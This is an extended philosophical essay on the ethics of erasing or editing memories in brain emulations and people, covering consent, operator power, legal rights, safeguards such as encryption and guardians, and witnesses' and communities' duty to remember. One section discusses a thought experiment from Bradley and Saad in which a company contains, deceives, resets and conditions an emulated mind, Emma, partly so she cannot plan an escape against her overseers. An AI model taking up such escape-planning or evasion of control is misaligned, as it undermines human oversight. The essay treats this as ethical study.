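An emulation could also ask for the first edit itself, as a nervous patient asks for a sedative before an operation. If it understood both edits when it asked, it has already consented to both, and agreeing again later adds nothing to that consent.

An operator could get consent without editing anything, by restoring a snapshot after every refusal and asking again in slightly different words. If the emulation has an independent 10% chance of agreeing each time, the chance of at least one yes in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The emulation that agreed would seem calm and well informed, but it might not know that it had already refused a dozen times. The operator would know about those refusals and would have no right to ignore them just because the emulation had forgotten them.

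### Consent given before the scan

Suppose that before her scan, Ruth signed a form allowing the laboratory to erase the memory of an assault from her emulation. When the engineers start the emulation, it remembers signing the form but asks them not to erase the memory.

Ruth's consent form doesn't entitle them to go ahead, whichever view of survival is right. If the emulation is a different person from Ruth, she could not consent for it, since it is competent to decide for itself. If it is the same person, it can withdraw consent, as any patient can between signing a form and having the operation, because consent is not a promise.

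Ruth may also have been unable to give well-informed consent. Kolber mentions that rescue workers, who are likely to experience trauma, could decide about memory-dampening drugs in advance. Meilaender asks whether anyone can "actually think this through knowledgeably in advance of the experience". Ruth at least knew the memory she wanted to erase, but she didn't know what it would be like to be an emulation, or how the memory would feel in a virtual body.

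The form matters more if the emulation wakes too confused to understand the question. The emulation is then in a similar position to the teacher with dementia, and Ruth's instructions are good evidence of what it would have wanted. If the confusion is likely to pass, the engineers should wait and ask.

The hardest case is when the laboratory edits the scan before running it for the first time. No emulation exists yet to ask, so Ruth's decision is more like a parent's choice for a future child than a patient's choice about her own treatment. The engineers could start the emulation unedited and ask it, which might cause it an hour of distress but would give it a say. If that hour would be agonising, they might be justified in relying on the form, provided they kept the original scan and told the emulation what they had done.

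### Whether a sealed snapshot lets an emulation withdraw

Ruth could not undo an erasure, but her emulation might be able to if the operator had sealed a snapshot just beforehand. The emulation could withdraw its consent only if it knew the snapshot existed and could have it restored on request. An operator who could refuse that request would still control the decision, so an independent custodian should hold the snapshot.

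Even then, withdrawing would become more costly the longer the emulation waited, because restoring the snapshot would erase everything since the edit.

The emulation would also face Ruth's original problem in reverse. Having forgotten the assault, it could not know what living with the memory was like, and it might ask for the memory back out of curiosity, even though it had once been desperate to lose it. It could first read a message it had written to itself before the edit, or look at a record of the event, and then decide. The operator could also start a copy from the snapshot and ask for its advice, but the copy would still have the nightmares the edit was meant to end.

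A better safeguard would be to agree on dates for asking the emulation again, such as a day, a week and a month after the edit, and to offer to restore the snapshot each time. By the last date, the emulation would have some experience of life without the memory, and if restored it would lose no more than a month of experience.

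## Edits made by those who control the computer

Consent protects Ruth partly because her psychiatrist can't change her memories without her cooperation. She has to turn up, swallow the pill and talk about the assault. An emulation's operator doesn't need its cooperation, so he can make an edit that the emulation has refused.

### Why an emulation is more exposed than a person

Anyone who can write to the storage that holds an emulation can alter, copy or delete it. They can do this from another country and pause the emulation first so that it notices nothing. The first abuses would probably be deleting the emulation, copying it or rolling it back to an earlier state, since these are much easier than making a precise edit.

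People who want to change a human memory have slower and cruder methods. A detective who wants Ruth to remember that her attacker had a beard has to question her, perhaps for hours. She may agree just to end the interview, and she can later tell a lawyer how he pressed her. A therapist who plants a false childhood memory first needs the patient's trust. Drugs such as propranolol have at best weakened a fear. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Ienca and Andorno accept that drugs and hypnosis threatened people's minds long before brain implants did, but argue that these methods are often unreliable and can't target particular brain processes well.

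An operator could also make the same edit to thousands of copies at once, whereas the detective has to work on one witness at a time. The operator might not even think of this as abuse. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. Since the new mind would earn more on the same hardware, owners would have a financial reason to erase "obsolete" minds often, much as companies now replace old software.

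Backups protect an emulation against some of these dangers but add others. *Cyborg Mind*, a book on the ethics of linking minds to computers, notes that an uploaded person would need backups in case of a virus or hardware failure, and asks who would have access to them. Someone who stole a backup of Omar's emulation could start it on their own computer, and the original might never find out.

### Chomanski's case for competing protectors

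Chomanski begins with a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she needs something in order to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. The person is less vulnerable if several independent people can supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if rules limit the other's freedom to refuse.

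By this measure, Omar's emulation is extremely vulnerable. It needs computing time to exist, and it may depend on a single operator for that time. Small children depend on their parents to a similar degree, but they grow up, whereas the emulation already has an adult's mind and may remain dependent for as long as it runs. Airline passengers also trust others with their lives, but they chose to board the plane.

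Chomanski uses a thought experiment to ask when it is permissible to create someone so dependent on another person. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with good prospects. The genie will also implant a device that lets a man called Balthasar change the child's personality and moods, or kill the child, at the press of a button. Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if everyone is selfish and cruel. The device is the same in both worlds, so Chomanski concludes that the answer depends on what people are likely to do with it. Most real people fall between these extremes. They mainly look after themselves and are sometimes too ignorant to help, so the task is to design institutions that give them a reason to treat emulations well.

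One could object that even a just Balthasar has too much power. Even if he never presses the button, the child grows up at his mercy, as a slave does with a kind master. Some of the republican political philosophers Chomanski discusses, who think people need protection from arbitrary power, would raise this objection. But they too would want institutions to take the device out of Balthasar's sole control.

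Chomanski doubts that it would be enough for a government to license those who create emulations, inspect their work and punish abuse, because the officials would be as imperfect as the engineers. Companies that profit from emulations would try to influence the licensing body. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and says there is little solid evidence that review boards protect research subjects. Voters could demand better, but few would make the effort to find out how emulations were being treated.

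He prefers a market in protection. Emulations that earned money could pay agencies to guard them and switch agencies if dissatisfied. Rival agencies would look out for neglected emulations, because these would be potential customers. Emulations might also be free to choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. People planning to be scanned could sign a contract with an agency beforehand, if they expected to survive as the emulation.

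The evidence about child protection and review boards doesn't show that private agencies would do better, since nobody has tried them. There are also several reasons to think that emulations would find it hard to use such a market:

- **Poverty.** Shulman and Bostrom expect that cheap copying could drive wages down to the cost of running the hardware. An emulation that earned only that much could not pay for protection.
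- **Ignorance.** An emulation has no reason to change agencies if its operator erases its memory of every abuse. A bad agency could also make its customers loyal by editing them.
- **Access.** Having more suppliers of computing time makes an emulation less dependent on any one of them. But if they all hold working copies, more people can edit or steal it.
- **Incapacity.** An emulated animal can't sign a contract, and neither can a badly confused human emulation. Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on an animal emulation's behalf and keep part of the damages, though he admits that they would then profit from abuse.

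Chomanski also admits that governments might compete to attract research by narrowing what counts as abuse, and he isn't sure how to prevent this. These problems suggest that competition needs a common minimum standard, including a right to move to another host, and courts to enforce it, but they don't show that a single authority would be better. With these protections, an emulation could choose among many hosts while giving only one of them access at a time.

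### The case of Emma

Bradley and Saad describe what might happen without such protection. A company builds Emma, an emulated mind, by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers, so she has no single original whose consent could even be a guide to her wishes. The company wants to be sure she is safe before it sells her services.

The staff secretly put Emma in situations where her values might conflict with humanity's interests, and sometimes trick her into thinking she has escaped into the real world. Whenever she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory of it, adjust her settings and test her again. They also regularly erase her memories when she behaves well, so that she can't develop a plan against them. To get rid of an unwanted thought, they make her feel fear or stress each time she has it, until she stops having it. In the end she deeply holds the values they chose,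 which feel like her own, and the staff also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on them.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company may wrong Emma: creating her for such a purpose, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political say. Erasing her memories makes several of these easier. If she remembered a hundred fake escapes, she would not believe in the next one, and if she remembered years of unpaid work, she might refuse to continue.

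The paper considers three defences the company might offer. First, it might say that Emma is dangerous and that it is protecting the public. The paper argues that the company knowingly created the danger, and that it destroyed many early versions that were too confused to threaten anyone. Second, the company might promise Emma enough pleasure later to make up for her suffering. But having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her, and pleasure for a later copy doesn't compensate one that the company has deleted. Third, the company might say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. But if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they all feared.

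The appeal to safety is the strongest of these defences, but it doesn't cover everything the company does. If Emma exists and might kill people, confining and monitoring her could be justified as quarantine is. That would not justify resetting her so that she always starts her paperwork feeling fresh from a holiday. Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would make her treatment hard to defend. One stage of her testing lasts about 10 million years of her subjective time, so a 1% chance amounts to an expected 100,000 years of such treatment. They don't predict that companies will treat emulations like this, or claim that nobody could make one safe ethically.

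Bradley and Saad extend the argument to AI systems that are not copies of a brain, in particular to capable, goal-pursuing successors of today's deep-learning systems. Their example, Antony, has senses, keeps learning from experience, and has a central hub that shares information among his specialised parts, which is enough for consciousness according to one leading theory. They argue that the chance that he matters morally is high enough to take seriously, especially since some philosophers think that having desires or being an agent could suffice without consciousness. They don't claim that he would certainly be conscious, or that most such systems would be like him. If Antony does matter, erasing his memories to control him could wrong him as it wrongs Emma. But nobody knows whether theories developed for brains apply to such systems, and some people hold that only living things can be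 conscious. It is also unclear what Antony would lose. Human experience is a guide to what an emulation loses by forgetting, but Antony might not mind losing memories that a person would treasure, or might suffer in ways that no human can imagine.

### Rights to mental integrity and psychological continuity

Ienca and Andorno propose four human rights to deal with new technologies that act on the brain: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. As Guevara and Muñoz quote them, mental integrity includes everyone's right "to protect their mental dimension from potential harm". Psychological continuity concerns "experiencing oneself as persisting through time as the same person". Ienca and Andorno think someone could threaten it by removing, changing, adding or replacing memories that matter to a person's sense of who they are.

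Taken literally, these definitions would miss some of the worst abuses of an emulation. If an operator secretly rolled Omar's emulation back by five months, it would still experience itself as the same person because it wouldn't know that anything was missing. A right to psychological continuity therefore has to protect the actual links between earlier and later states, as well as the feeling of being the same person. Similarly, erasing one dull afternoon might do no noticeable harm, but it would still be an intrusion if the emulation hadn't agreed to it. Cognitive liberty helps here because it includes the right to refuse any change to one's mind, even a harmless one.

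Some existing law protects minds in general terms. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* reports that the Chilean Congress approved a constitutional reform in April 2021 endorsing rights to physical and mental integrity. The paper also mentions a later United Nations resolution on neurotechnology and human rights.

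The phrase "mental integrity" could cover an emulation, but narrower wording might not. In *On Neurorights* (2021), Ienca quotes an early definition of cognitive liberty as the right to control one's own consciousness and "electrochemical thought process". An emulation only simulates such a process. *Neurorights*, a comparison of legal reforms, describes mental integrity as protection against interference with a person's "neural functioning". A court would have to decide whether that includes the functioning of simulated neurons.

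Guevara and Muñoz want the law to protect the whole person, including the body and its surroundings, and not just the brain. If courts counted virtual bodies as bodies, this could protect emulations better than a law covering only the brain, because it would also apply to an operator who changed how a memory felt by altering only the virtual body.

A bigger obstacle is that the word "everyone" may not include emulations. Ienca and Andorno use the standard definition of human rights as rights people have simply because they are human beings. A court might decide that Ruth's emulation is not a human being, however its brain works, and treat it as property or as data about Ruth. If it were legally data, the law could protect Ruth instead of the emulation. Article 8 of the Charter gives people a right to see data collected about them and to have it corrected, so Ruth might be able to demand that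 the laboratory "correct" the emulation's memories. Ienca and Andorno point out that information about brain activity is hard to separate from the activity that produces it. With an emulation, the two can't be separated at all, because changing the record changes the mind.

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* proposes a list of rights for conscious emulations, including the right not to have their source code manipulated against their will. This avoids the biological wording, but it would not help Ruth. A simpler rule would forbid changing a person's memories without consent by any means, and would define a person by mental capacities rather than species. However, countries might be slow to agree to this. Ienca and Andorno cite the legal scholar Philip Alston, who thinks a new human right should be precise and capable of winning very wide international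 agreement. There is no such agreement yet about the moral status of software.

### Encryption keys and tamper-evident logs

Even a well-worded right would not physically stop anyone from editing an emulation. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the technology's dangers depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think publishing the software openly would make emulation safer if the computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they are hopelessly insecure.

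One safeguard would be to let the emulation hold the encryption keys to its own snapshots. Without the key, a thief could not run a stolen snapshot, and an operator could not find and change a particular memory in it. The operator could still delete the file or refuse to run it. Encryption also gives little protection while the emulation is running, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt data before working on it. An operator who controlled the computer could then change the emulation directly or find the key in its memory. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, suggests that encrypted simulation or special tamper-resistant hardware might help, but even these would not stop an operator from threatening the emulation until it gave up the key. An emulation that has stopped running also can't supply the key to restart itself, so somebody else has to hold a copy.

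A *tamper-evident log* would make edits harder to hide. The computer would add an entry whenever anyone copied the emulation, restored it from a snapshot or changed its data from outside the simulation. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before, so altering an old entry would make the later codes wrong. Outsiders who kept the latest code could tell if the operator replaced the whole log.

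Such a log would preserve evidence of abuse that a rollback had erased from the victim's memory, but it would not prevent the abuse. It would also fail if a thief ran a stolen copy on a computer that kept no log. An entry might show that somebody changed 40,000 connections on Tuesday, but someone would still have to investigate whether the emulation had agreed and what it had forgotten.

### Independent guardians and a ban on ownership

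Independent guardians could investigate, hold the spare key and block edits. Suppose special hardware blocked any change to an emulation's memory unless the emulation and three guardians all approved. If each guardian had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three were corrupt would be one in a thousand. The guardians could also compare the emulation with an earlier snapshot to check that the operator hadn't edited it to make it approve the change.

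That calculation is too optimistic if the operator pays all three guardians, or if they all trust the same bad expert. Bradley and Saad consider a welfare officer inside Emma's company and think this would give her much less than a proper say, partly because her life also depends on laws and markets outside the company. Requiring more approvals would also slow down urgent treatment, and a guardian who refused approval too readily could leave an emulation in pain.

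Guardians might be too slow. Emma's 10 million subjective years take just under two calendar years. If a single emulation lived at that pace, it would experience a year about every six seconds, and a guardian who took an hour to answer its complaint would be more than 500 subjective years late. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether emulations should have a right to run in real time so that they can interact with the rest of society. Such a right would also give guardians time to act.

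The law could also ban anyone from owning a running mind. A company could then no longer sell Emma, or defend deleting her by claiming she was its property. She could sue the company, and could leave if another host would take her. But a ban would not stop hackers or others willing to break the law in secret. Chomanski suggests that protection agencies might find hidden laboratories by monitoring energy use. This would work better against a large operation than against one stolen copy.

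A company that didn't own Emma could still own the computer she ran on and threaten to switch it off. Sandberg proposes giving emulations ownership or legal protection of their hardware, since it is in a sense their body. This would prevent that threat, as long as emulations could afford the hardware or the law required somebody to provide it. The ban would also have to cover snapshots. Otherwise, a company could stop Emma, edit the file while the company legally owned it, and restart her.

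## The duty to remember, for witnesses and for communities

Encryption keys and guardians protect a memory from other people, but they don't determine whether its owner may destroy it when others need it. Yang uses a murder case to test the claim that people must keep memories on which others depend. A woman hides in a closet while a man commits the murder. She is the only witness, the man never notices her, and the police haven't caught him. She now has PTSD and asks a doctor to erase the memory.

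### The only witness

One can argue as follows that she must keep it:

1. People ought to prevent serious harm to others when they can do so at a reasonable cost to themselves.
2. By keeping her memory, the witness can help the police catch a murderer who may kill again.
3. The cost of keeping it is reasonable.
4. So she ought to keep it.

First Things' *Why Remember?* supports the second premise by arguing that a prosecution may depend on victims and witnesses remembering as clearly as possible. Kolber describes the resulting conflict between a person's right to modify his memories and society's interest in evidence.

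Yang doubts that the witness's memory is reliable enough to create a duty. Fear, bias and misleading questions can change what she remembers, and a court can't always check her account against other evidence. Even when it can, whoever interprets that evidence relies on memory, which may also be wrong. But imperfect evidence can still be useful. Suppose the police have ten equally likely suspects, and witnesses in her position pick the right man six times out of ten. Her choice would raise the probability that the man she picked is guilty from 10% to 60%. That wouldn't justify convicting him, but it would tell the police whom to investigate first. The worry about interpretation applies to every kind of evidence, including fingerprints, so it gives no special reason to allow this memory to be erased.

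Yang's reply about recording is stronger. The witness could describe the man to a police artist, give a sworn statement, and then have the memory erased. Lawyers have tried taking testimony remotely over encrypted connections soon after an event, so she might not have to wait long for the erasure.

However, people can often recognise a face that they can't describe, so a sketch preserves less than she knows. A recording also can't answer new questions. If the police arrest someone next year, his lawyer will want to ask how well she could see from the closet and whether she had already seen his photograph in a newspaper. Nobody could have asked on his behalf before he was a suspect. A recording can largely replace her memory only after both sides have questioned her.

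Dampening the memory might spare her the choice. Yang points out that a court needs to know that the man was about six feet tall, not how frightened she felt when she saw him. If propranolol or therapy weakened the fear but left her memory of the facts intact, she could recover and still testify.

Feelings do matter to courts in other ways, though. *Memory and Punishment* argues that decisions about whom to punish, and how much, depend on how the offender, the court and the wider community remember the crime. A witness who describes a murder calmly might make it seem less terrible than it was. She might also lose interest in testifying. Lavazza remarks that victims of abuse are often the best people to fight it, and that their commitment may weaken once the memory stops moving them. Yang replies that overwhelming distress can also prevent a witness from giving evidence. Both effects seem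 possible, and which is more likely depends on the patient. A woman who panics whenever she mentions the murder will probably be a better witness after treatment.

Whether it is reasonable to ask a witness to keep a memory depends on how much she suffers from it and for how long. When a murderer is free, others can fairly ask her to wait a month for a hearing, with treatment in the meantime, but not to have nightmares for twenty years in case the police find a suspect.

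Nakazawa, Tachibana and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuroethics of Memory's Social Value*, are more permissive. They think society must accept the loss of a valuable memory if PTSD treatment erases it. They imagine a woman who witnessed a murder, and whose memory of it is precious to the victim's family as a last memory of the person they lost. They argue that she may still erase it because it directly causes her illness, whereas its connection to the family's wellbeing is accidental. That seems too quick, since the family's loss is just as real if the connection is accidental. But before her treatment, the witness could meet much of the family's need by telling them what she saw. Nakazawa and colleagues make an exception for a murderer who wants to forget his crime, because he would be destroying evidence against himself.

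A moral duty to keep a memory need not be a legal one. Courts can order people to testify, which may take a few days, but an order to keep a traumatic memory would affect the witness every day until the trial. A more proportionate law would require her to give her evidence before any erasure, and allow dampening at once. Ruth has already made a police statement, so the main loss to the investigation if her memory were erased would be that she could no longer recognise the man or answer further questions.

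### When many people forget

Lavazza (2015), in *Erasing traumatic memories*, argues that erasures which seem harmless one at a time can together harm everyone, including the people who chose them. He calls these "composition effects". His argument appeals to freedom, the value that defenders of erasure usually invoke:

1. People can exercise their freedom only under certain conditions, such as reasonable safety from attack.
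2. If many people erase their memories of crimes, those conditions get worse.
3. So unlimited freedom to erase memories can reduce everyone's freedom.

A victim who forgets her attacker leaves him free to attack someone else, or to attack her again. If many victims erase such memories, some people who now obey the law because they fear prison may decide that crime is worth the risk. Suppose that in a city of one million, each erasure raises every resident's yearly risk of assault by one in 100 million. Nobody would notice the effect of a single erasure, but 1,000 erasures would lead to ten more assaults a year on average.

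Lavazza compares this to choosing the sex of one's children. Each couple may have a harmless reason to want a boy, but if most couples choose boys, many of those boys won't be able to find wives. Limiting everyone's choice could then leave nearly everyone better off.

Lavazza's most detailed example is a patriarchal society in which men abuse most women, and anyone who protests is shunned. Some women find their situation so unbearable that they rebel, and this occasionally brings progress. Then a safe pill that erases memories of abuse becomes available. Each woman who takes it feels better for a while, but fewer protest, and the men may become more violent because the women no longer seem to suffer much. He suggests that the men lose something too, since they never experience relationships between equals.

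The example supports Lavazza's claim that relieving individuals' suffering can harm society, but it doesn't follow that the society should ban the pill. A ban would make women keep suffering because their suffering might eventually provoke reform, even though the men cause the harm. It might not work either, because these women kept their memories for years and most stayed silent. He also admits that individual rebellion can make things worse by provoking violence.

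When people forget a crime, society becomes less safe mainly because they can no longer report it. The argument therefore gives governments a strong reason to make reporting safe and to collect evidence before an erasure, but a weaker reason to forbid the erasure once the evidence has been collected. Yang adds that it is hard to weigh better mental health against a loss of justice, and that some ideologies could exploit appeals to the collective good, for instance to justify hatred.

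### How communities remember

A community can remember an event that none of its members lived through. London has a monument to the Great Fire of 1666, and schools teach children about it. Collective memory consists largely of such shared practices and stories, so it includes more than individuals' own recollections.

A community's shared memory can also be less than the sum of its members' memories. In the patriarchal society Lavazza describes, most of the women remember abuse, but because they keep silent, their society has no shared memory of it. Nakazawa and colleagues say that private memories become collective when people share them through language.

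In *The Ethics of Memory*, Margalit (2002) asks whether a duty to remember would fall on a community as a whole or on each member. If it falls on the community, members can share the work. Historians can collect testimony, teachers can pass it on, and a survivor can forget without anyone having failed in the duty.

Trakas reports a similar claim by Bublitz and Dresler, that erasing one person's memory would not necessarily undermine collective historical memory. This is plausible because people can commemorate an event, by honouring the dead and learning from what happened, without reliving it. But the claim holds only if somebody has passed the memory on. The community loses little when a survivor whose testimony is in an archive forgets, but if the last survivor of a massacre forgets without ever having spoken, nobody can recover what she knew.

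### Grounds for a duty to remember atrocities

French intellectuals introduced the phrase "duty to remember" in the 1970s, according to Trakas, and people later associated it with the Holocaust. Philosophers have defended the duty by appealing to justice, prevention and care.

The argument from justice is that forgetting an atrocity wrongs its victims again. If nobody remembers a massacre, the killers escape responsibility and nobody acknowledges what the survivors suffered. According to Yang, the philosopher Paul Ricoeur held that people do justice by passing on what they have received from the past. But the people with the strongest claim are often dead, and it is unclear how the living can owe them anything. Still, survivors and relatives can demand the truth, and many people care while they are alive about whether others will know how they died.

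Ricoeur disliked the phrase "duty to remember", which he thought overly burdensome and open to misuse. A leader can cite such a duty to demand loyalty to an official version of the past. Ricoeur preferred to speak of "the work of memory", which suggests that people have to examine the past, including wrongs committed by their own side.

Some people defend a duty to remember on the grounds that those who know how an atrocity happened are better able to stop the next one. This defence depends on the consequences of remembering, which vary. Margalit warns that memory leads to revenge as often as to reconciliation. Trakas reports that Ricoeur and the historian Tzvetan Todorov were concerned that politicians turn sacred memories into weapons. Preventing atrocities is therefore a reason to remember how neighbours came to kill one another, but not to rehearse a list of grievances.

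Margalit develops the appeal to care. He distinguishes "thick" relations, such as those with family, friends and fellow citizens, from "thin" relations with people we are connected to only by being human. Shared memories hold thick relations together, so he thinks we mainly owe remembrance to people who are close to us. His book grew out of a newspaper story about an army officer who could not remember the name of a soldier killed under his command. People reproached him because forgetting the name suggested that he hadn't cared about the soldier, even though remembering it would not have brought the soldier back or prevented another death.

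The philosopher Jeffrey Blustein agrees that good consequences can't fully explain the duty. Trakas attributes to him and Margalit the view that remembering someone can be valuable in itself because it expresses care. But Blustein thinks the right balance between remembering and forgetting depends on a community's circumstances and its other responsibilities, so people shouldn't always remember as much as possible.

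Margalit generally bases the duty to remember on close relationships, but he makes an exception for crimes that attack the very idea of a shared humanity, such as the Holocaust. He thinks everyone should remember these crimes, including people with no close ties to the victims. He sees a practical difficulty in this, since humanity is not yet a community with shared memories and it is unclear who should remember on its behalf.

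Justice, prevention and care call for different kinds of remembering. An accurate public record can do much of what justice and prevention require, whoever keeps it. Care is more personal, since a museum can't take the place of a survivor who misses her brother. But care doesn't require her to keep the worst images. She could erase her memory of seeing him murdered and still remember his jokes, know how he died, and visit his grave.

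### The burden on survivors

The President's Council on Bioethics believed that communities have an obligation to remember certain events. In a passage Yang quotes, it said this obligation falls "disproportionately, one might even say unfairly" on those who lived through them. It also said that nobody should force survivors to keep painful memories for the benefit of others.

Margalit heard his parents have a version of this debate when he was a child. They lived in Palestine, and the Nazis had destroyed their large families in Europe. As he reconstructs it, his mother thought the only honourable role left for the surviving Jews was to form communities of memory, like the candles Jews light for the dead. His father answered, "We, the remaining Jews, are people, not candles." He thought it horrible to live only to preserve the memory of the dead, and wanted a community that looked mainly to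 the future.

Nakazawa and colleagues support the father's side with Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. They imagine the last living witness to a wartime massacre, who has PTSD. Her memory is proof that the victims existed and that someone killed them. But if society made her stop treatment to preserve that proof, it would be using her as "a mere storage device". They regard keeping such a memory as *supererogatory*, meaning good to do but not wrong to omit. Their example is a firefighter who could erase sad memories of past fires but keeps them to teach the public about safety.

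The argument rules out forcing the witness to suffer, but it doesn't settle whether she has any duty. Asking her to spend an afternoon recording her testimony, with a doctor present, would not treat her as a storage device. If the record would let hundreds of families know what happened to their relatives, refusing without a good reason could be wrong. Keeping the memory for the rest of her life is a far greater sacrifice and seems supererogatory.

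Lavazza thinks that a single Holocaust survivor who chose to forget would not harm society, but that it would be disastrous if all of them did. He suggests offering erasure to those who suffer most, or asking enough survivors to volunteer to keep their memories. Volunteers would be taking an active part in a cause they valued, rather than being used as mere instruments. Many survivors have wanted to bear witness. However, a community that relies on volunteers has to make it easy to refuse and to stop later. It should also take on as much of the burden as it can, by paying for treatment and recording testimony early so that survivors don't have to repeat it.

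Yang rejects a universal duty to preserve collective memories for a further reason. In a society whose members hold different values, he argues, an obligation on everyone needs a *public reason*, one that doesn't depend on a particular group's idea of a good life. He considers three standards for such a reason, which he takes from the philosopher Kevin Vallier:

- **Intelligibility** requires only that others can understand the reason. Yang thinks this is too weak, because people can understand a reason without accepting that it binds them.
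- **Shareability** requires all citizens to accept the reason. Yang thinks this is unrealistic.
- **Accessibility** requires a reason that all citizens can assess by widely accepted standards. Yang thinks a duty to remember fails this test too, because citizens disagree about which memories to preserve, by what means, and at what cost to individuals.

Lavazza's argument from composition effects might seem accessible because it predicts harms that everyone wants to avoid. Yang replies that people who trust regulation, or society's ability to adapt, will not accept the prediction. But an argument is accessible to people if they can assess it, even if they disagree with it. Yang seems to be applying the stricter standard of shareability, which he has already called unrealistic.

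His objection is more convincing when it concerns the size of the burden. A small tax for an archive is easier to justify to people with different values than a rule that makes some of them live with their trauma. This again supports placing the duty on the community as a whole.

### The case for forgetting

The journalist David Rieff, who reported on the war in Bosnia, argues in *In Praise of Forgetting* (2016) that collective memory often keeps old hatreds alive, and that peace sometimes requires communities to leave a wrong in the past. The wars in Yugoslavia illustrate his worry. In 1989 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević addressed a huge crowd at the site of a battle fought in 1389, and within a few years the country was at war.

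Rulers have tried to impose such forgetting by law. In 1598, after more than thirty years of wars between French Catholics and Protestants, King Henry IV issued the Edict of Nantes. Its first article declared that the memory of everything that had happened should remain extinguished, as if it had never occurred. France then had about two decades without another religious war. But Protestants rebelled in the 1620s, and many fled the country after Louis XIV revoked the Edict in 1685. The Edict also gave Protestants rights to worship and let them keep fortified towns, so it is hard to know how much of the peace came from the order to forget.

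According to a common account, Charles de Gaulle protected the glory of France after the Second World War by keeping quiet about Vichy, the government that had collaborated with Germany, and the buried memories then made the country behave irrationally. Margalit is sceptical because this account treats a nation like one of Freud's patients. He similarly doubts the hope behind South Africa's truth commission that revealing the truth about the past will by itself bring reconciliation, but he still thinks there are good moral reasons to seek the truth.

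Rieff may be right that some communities would be safer if they talked less about old wrongs, but this gives little support to erasing anyone's memory. Nobody in Milošević's crowd remembered 1389, so no treatment of individual memories could have removed the grievance. People who keep silent can also speak again if their former enemies start to deny the crime, which they couldn't do if they had erased their memories.

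Erasure also prevents forgiveness. As Elisabeth's case showed, forgiving is not the same as forgetting. Trakas reports Blustein's view that someone who forgives still recalls the wrong, but with less intense and intrusive feelings. Dampening might make forgiveness easier for a survivor.

### A sealed snapshot as testimony

Suppose Omar's emulation is the only witness who could identify the intruder who attacked it. If the virtual city recorded the attack, investigators may not need the emulation's memory. If it didn't, the operator can seal a snapshot of the emulation to preserve the evidence, then erase the memory from the running copy so that it recovers.

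A snapshot would be better evidence than a recorded statement. If the police found a suspect a year later, an operator could start a copy from the snapshot, and the copy could look at the suspect and answer his lawyer's questions. The copy's memory would not have faded or changed during that year, though it would still contain any mistakes in the sealed snapshot.

But unless engineers learn to read memories from stored data, consulting the snapshot means waking someone in distress. The copy would feel as if the attack had just happened. Like a copy made to try out an edit, it could go back on the earlier agreement, so the court should ask whether it still agrees. The court should also offer it the same treatment as the emulation that forgot. Waking a new copy for each hearing would be worse than keeping one awake, because every copy would start with untreated fear. Waking new copies would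 also let a lawyer rehearse questions on several of them and show the court only the most helpful answers, so both sides should be present whenever anyone wakes a copy.

The snapshot can still greatly reduce suffering. If there is a 10% chance that a court will need a copy for two hours, the expected distress is 12 minutes, provided the copy then receives treatment, whereas an emulation that kept the memory might have nightmares for years.

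So a snapshot makes the duty to provide evidence easier to fulfil but doesn't remove it, and the remaining burden falls on a copy. The woman in the closet might reasonably refuse to keep her memory for years, but an emulation that could easily have sealed a snapshot first would need a better reason for erasing its only evidence against a murderer.

An archive of snapshots could serve justice and prevention after an atrocity in much the same way, but it could not replace the remembrance people owe to those they love. An inactive snapshot can contain the memory of a dead brother, but nobody is remembering him. An emulation that owes him remembrance has to keep some memory of him itself.

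### A thousand copies of one survivor

If an emulation survives a massacre and an operator then starts a thousand copies of it, every copy can describe the killings. Their accounts agree because the copies all inherited one memory, including any mistakes in it.

Suppose a court wants to know whether the killers in a massacre wore uniforms, and at first thinks yes and no equally likely. Each witness is right about this 80% of the time. If three independent witnesses all say yes, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If a thousand copies of one witness, all made after the massacre, say yes, the probability is still 80%. The court should therefore ask every emulated witness when it split from the others. Two copies that separated before the massacre and watched it from different streets would be two witnesses, although they might share the same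 prejudices.

The copies count as one source of evidence, but each has its own nightmares and so its own claim to relief. The court needs only one copy's memory, so the other 999 could forget without any loss of testimony. Copying therefore eases the duty to preserve evidence for almost all of them, as saving a snapshot does.

But it also makes Lavazza's composition effects more dangerous. If 1,000 unrelated survivors each had a 90% chance of choosing erasure and decided independently, at least one would almost certainly remember. A thousand copies that have only just separated are likely to reason alike. Each may expect the other 999 to remember, and if they all decide the same way, there is a 90% chance that none of them will. To preserve the memory, they would have to coordinate, by drawing lots or by sealing one snapshot for all of them.

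Caring about the dead is harder to divide among copies than testifying about them. If the massacre killed the original's brother, each copy remembers growing up with him. One copy can testify about his death for all the others, but it can't love him on their behalf. Copying therefore changes how many of them need to keep the evidence, but not what each has reason to remember about him.

### Editing everyone at once

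Rulers have long tried to control what their subjects remember. Margalit explains that authoritarian and traditional regimes base their right to govern on past events, so they want a monopoly on the past. Stalin's officials retouched photographs to remove people who had fallen out of favour, but those who had known the missing people still remembered them and could tell their children. A human censor can control public records and frighten witnesses into silence, but can't alter every witness's memory.

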